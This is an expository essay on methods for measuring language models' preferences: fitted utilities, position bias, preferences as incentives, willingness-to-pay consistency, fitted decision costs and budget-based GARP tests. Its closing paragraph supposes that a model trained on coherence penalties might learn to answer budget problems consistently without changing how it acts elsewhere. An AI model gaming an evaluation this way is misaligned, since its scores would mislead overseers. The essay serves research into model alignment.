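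Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as measuring *stated* preferences. A model that answers "A" doesn't receive a kayak or reduce poverty, so strictly speaking it has chosen only between two letters. The same procedure works when the model plays a character. When they told a model to answer as various American politicians, its fitted utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Fitted utilities can therefore describe a character the model is imitating, and a good fit doesn't show whether the model's usual answers also come from playing a character.

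The forced choice also can't reveal a preferential gap, because the model has no way to answer that it can't compare the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. But an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences too, since it ranks them equally.

### When answers follow the position

Some models tend to answer "A" whichever outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues found that this was rarer in larger models. But GPT-4o still tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", on pairs where they had no clear favourite.

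They count such answers as indifference. If a model always answers "A", it chooses each outcome in half of the pooled answers, so the fitted utility model gives both outcomes the same average utility. As evidence, they describe GPT-4o answering "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They also found that fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when they pooled the two orders.

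The car example shows that GPT-4o was not simply ignoring the options. But the added $7,000 is much larger than Savage's small bonus. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000 and valued every extra dollar, it should choose $3,001 in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times at $3,500, it might have a preferential gap and answer "A" by default, or it might have a habit of answering "A" that is strong enough to outweigh several hundred dollars. Allowing the answers "equally good" and "I don't know", as Nielsen and Rigotti did with people, would help separate these explanations.

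The better predictions are weaker evidence, because pooling the two orders cancels out a habit of answering "A" and so should improve the predictions even if the habit has nothing to do with indifference.

### A model that usually answers "the first one"

Suppose a model choosing between outcomes x and y answers "the first one" 90 per cent of the time, whichever outcome is listed first. If it were asked ten times in each order, it would typically choose x nine times when x is listed first and once when y is listed first.

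| Order | Chooses x | Chooses y |
|---|---|---|
| x first | 9 | 1 |
| y first | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The total suggests that the model doesn't favor either outcome overall. If coming first adds the same amount to the utility of either outcome, then by the logit formula x and y have equal utility and that amount is 2.2.

The total doesn't show that advantage. A model that answered at random, regardless of the order, would also choose each outcome about ten times. We also can't tell from the total why the model follows the order. The model might be indifferent, have a preferential gap, or answer "the first one" without comparing the outcomes.

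A strong position habit also makes other preferences look weaker. Suppose the utility of x is one unit higher than that of y. Without the habit, the model would choose x 73 per cent of the time. With it, the model chooses x 96 per cent of the time when x comes first and 23 per cent when it comes second. The average is about 60 per cent, and an observer who fitted utilities to it would estimate the difference at 0.4 instead of 1. The observer could avoid this by keeping the orders separate and estimating the effect of position along with the utilities.

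These effects can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, such as film summaries. The models chose the first text between 11 and 92 per cent of the time, and order decided the choice for a median of 40 per cent of items. The rate can also change between runs of the same test. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another on the same day, so a correction based on one run could be wrong for the next.

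A model's choice may depend on an option's position or its label. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a version of the model Qwen picked the best image for each of 300 prompts. After the researchers replaced the letter labels with codes unrelated to the order, it still picked the first image 51.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent expected by chance. The model was therefore favouring the position rather than the letter. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) summarises work by Zheng and colleagues in which other models do seem to favour particular labels.

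*Off-Target Effects* also shows that averages can hide the effects of answer order. Its experiment varied the position of the answer "unknown" in multiple-choice questions. Using one fixed order instead of averaging over all of them changed the model's overall rate of choosing "unknown" by 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8 per cent of questions the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the order changed.

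*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position matters most when two options are close in utility. We would expect this if models use position to break ties, but a fixed advantage for the first option would have a similar effect. In the worked example, swapping the order changes how often the model chooses x by 80 percentage points when the utilities are equal, and by only about six when x is five units ahead. So the finding doesn't show that the model is exactly indifferent whenever it follows the order.

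### Do the fitted preferences act as incentives?

If a model values the outcomes it ranks highly, its ranking might affect what it does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the rankings carry over from picking a lettered option to answering freely, but the models still only said what they would choose.

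Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains involved saving various numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, country or species, and the fourth consisted of government policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every domain. Some choices were easy to predict, because the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. But the average was still 92.1 per cent for policies, which had no such numbers to compare.

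When a model's answer wasn't clearly "A" or "B", Zhou and Ackerman gave half a vote to each outcome, so a model that refuses to say whose life matters more gets the same record as one that ranks the two lives equally.

They then asked the models to write competition entries: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For one entry the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome went with which.

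More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. Among the rest, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage, and larger differences in fitted utility didn't produce one. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

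The same judges could detect other influences on the writing.

| Prompt for one entry | Prompt for the other entry | Win rate of the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked outcome | Lower-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls the model "skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

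The models wrote better when urged to do well, so they had room to improve and the judges could notice the improvement. They wrote worse when winning would lead to a harmful outcome, which suggests that they don't simply ignore the consequences of winning.

But an agent that wants an outcome has a reason to work for it only if it thinks the work will help. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, so they could have preferred an outcome without writing any better to bring it about. The effect of harmful outcomes is some evidence against this explanation, but a trained reluctance to help with anything harmful could also produce that effect, whether or not the models believed the promise.

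Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way don't act as incentives, and that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence is strong for the kinds of writing they tested, though they didn't include the most advanced models. They also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Fitted preferences may therefore predict choices and recommendations better than they predict effort. Such preferences would still matter if someone asked a model which of two aid projects to fund, because its choice could decide where the money went.

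### Asking for amounts of money

A model's answers to different questions may be inconsistent even if one type of answer can be predicted accurately. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this by having six models read a description of someone's preferences and judge what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The answers concern an imagined customer's preferences, not the models' own.

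Suppose room X costs $200 and room Y costs $300. Asked about each room separately, a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $260 for X and $340 for Y. At the listed prices, X leaves her $60 better off and Y $40, so X is the better offer by $20. We can also ask the model how much the price of Y would have to change to make her indifferent between the offers. Its earlier estimates imply that Y would have to cost $20 less. If its answer is instead that Y could cost $30 more, the two results conflict by $50, and a booking program would choose a different room depending on which question it used.

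Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for one set of dollar values that fitted the average answers. They let each flight, apartment or room have any value, so they didn't need to assume which features the customer cared about. They could rule out a single utility function in all nine groups of questions for five of the six models, and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B.

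The best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels, depending on the model. In 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, again depending on the model, the model clearly favoured one offer when asked one way and the other offer when asked the other way.

These results are compatible with the high accuracy Zhou and Ackerman found, because a model can choose Y over X every time and still give inconsistent amounts. Zhou and Ackerman asked only for choices between two outcomes, whereas Ford and colleagues compared answers to two different questions and required the amounts to match as well as the rankings.

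The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer whatever she buys, which may not be true if she has a tight budget. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and without a comparable test on people we can't tell whether the models are less consistent. The results also don't show which answer is closer to what a real customer wants.

### Fitting costs to decisions and stated probabilities

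When the result of a choice is uncertain, as it was for the doctor deciding whether to treat a possible heart attack, we need to know what the agent believes as well as what it chooses.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a particular condition. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. They then used the logit form to estimate how much weight each model seemed to give to avoiding a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

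Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 5 and a deferral 0.5, and the patient is ill with probability q. The expected loss is 1 − q for diagnosing the illness and 5q for ruling it out. A model that minimised expected loss would rule the illness out when q was below 0.1, diagnose it when q was above 0.5, and defer in between. Its decisions near those thresholds would therefore reveal the relative losses.

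The best-fitting costs were a better guide to the models' decisions than the costs the models stated. The best-fitting costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they would use, their answers matched only 24 to 60 per cent. The models also tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

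A high match isn't always informative. A model that deferred every time would match perfectly if we set the penalty for deferring to zero, but we would learn nothing about how it weighed the two kinds of error. Some models deferred almost every time in some conditions.

The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. When the researchers included a probability in the question, between 85 and 100 per cent of decisions matched, but the best-fitting costs changed considerably, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. If the costs were a stable feature of the model, repeating its estimate in the prompt shouldn't change how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

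Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but some overshot, some fell short, and some moved in the wrong direction. The researchers had predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions if the model fully adopted the requested costs, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. When they instead used the costs that each model seemed to have adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because they estimated the adopted costs from the same decisions they were trying to explain.

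### Testing models with budgets

Economists have also given language models the kind of budget problems they use to test shoppers. As Andrews recounts, Yiting Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 in 2023, using decisions about food, risk, time and sharing money. GPT-3.5's average CCEI, the standard index of consistency, was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments.

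GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the test also had limits. Each problem involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. Very simple rules can also pass the test. A program that always spends half its money on each good would get a perfect score at any prices, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities, but we would have no other reason to think it valued the goods.

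Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate and train models. A researcher could give a model a role, such as planning someone's groceries, and ask it to divide a budget at many different prices. One minus the CCEI would then serve as a penalty during training. Nobody would have to supply the right answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with one another. By Afriat's theorem, answers that satisfy GARP are consistent with maximising some utility function.

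Andrews also shows how to avoid the exact cost ties that can leave the CCEI at 1 despite a violation. Such ties are practically impossible if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

Andrews also proposes testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 60 per cent. If it will bet at those odds, someone can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. A researcher can use the size of this guaranteed loss as a penalty, again without knowing whether it will rain. Another proposed test checks whether a model's choices under uncertainty fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

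Andrews hopes that budget tests will be more demanding in richer settings, since it is much easier to get thousands of answers from a model than from a person. But Crawford and Tian's simulations showed that random spending on many goods usually passes GARP, so adding goods alone may not make the tests more demanding. Researchers would probably also need many more budgets, or larger differences in prices, to detect a model that spends at random.

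Andrews suggests keeping a model's role fixed within each test, because there is no obvious reason why a model acting as a cautious saver should choose like one acting as a gambler. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which giving models roles such as "economist" substantially reduced how well they satisfied GARP. But if a model is consistent only within each role, a passing score applies only to the role tested, and we would need other evidence to learn whether anything carries over between roles.

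Andrews warns that coherence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model could satisfy all of these conditions with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, so he presents the penalties as an addition to other training methods and tests. If developers use them to train a model, it may learn to answer budget problems consistently without changing how it acts elsewhere. A high score would then be weaker evidence that the model has goals of its own.
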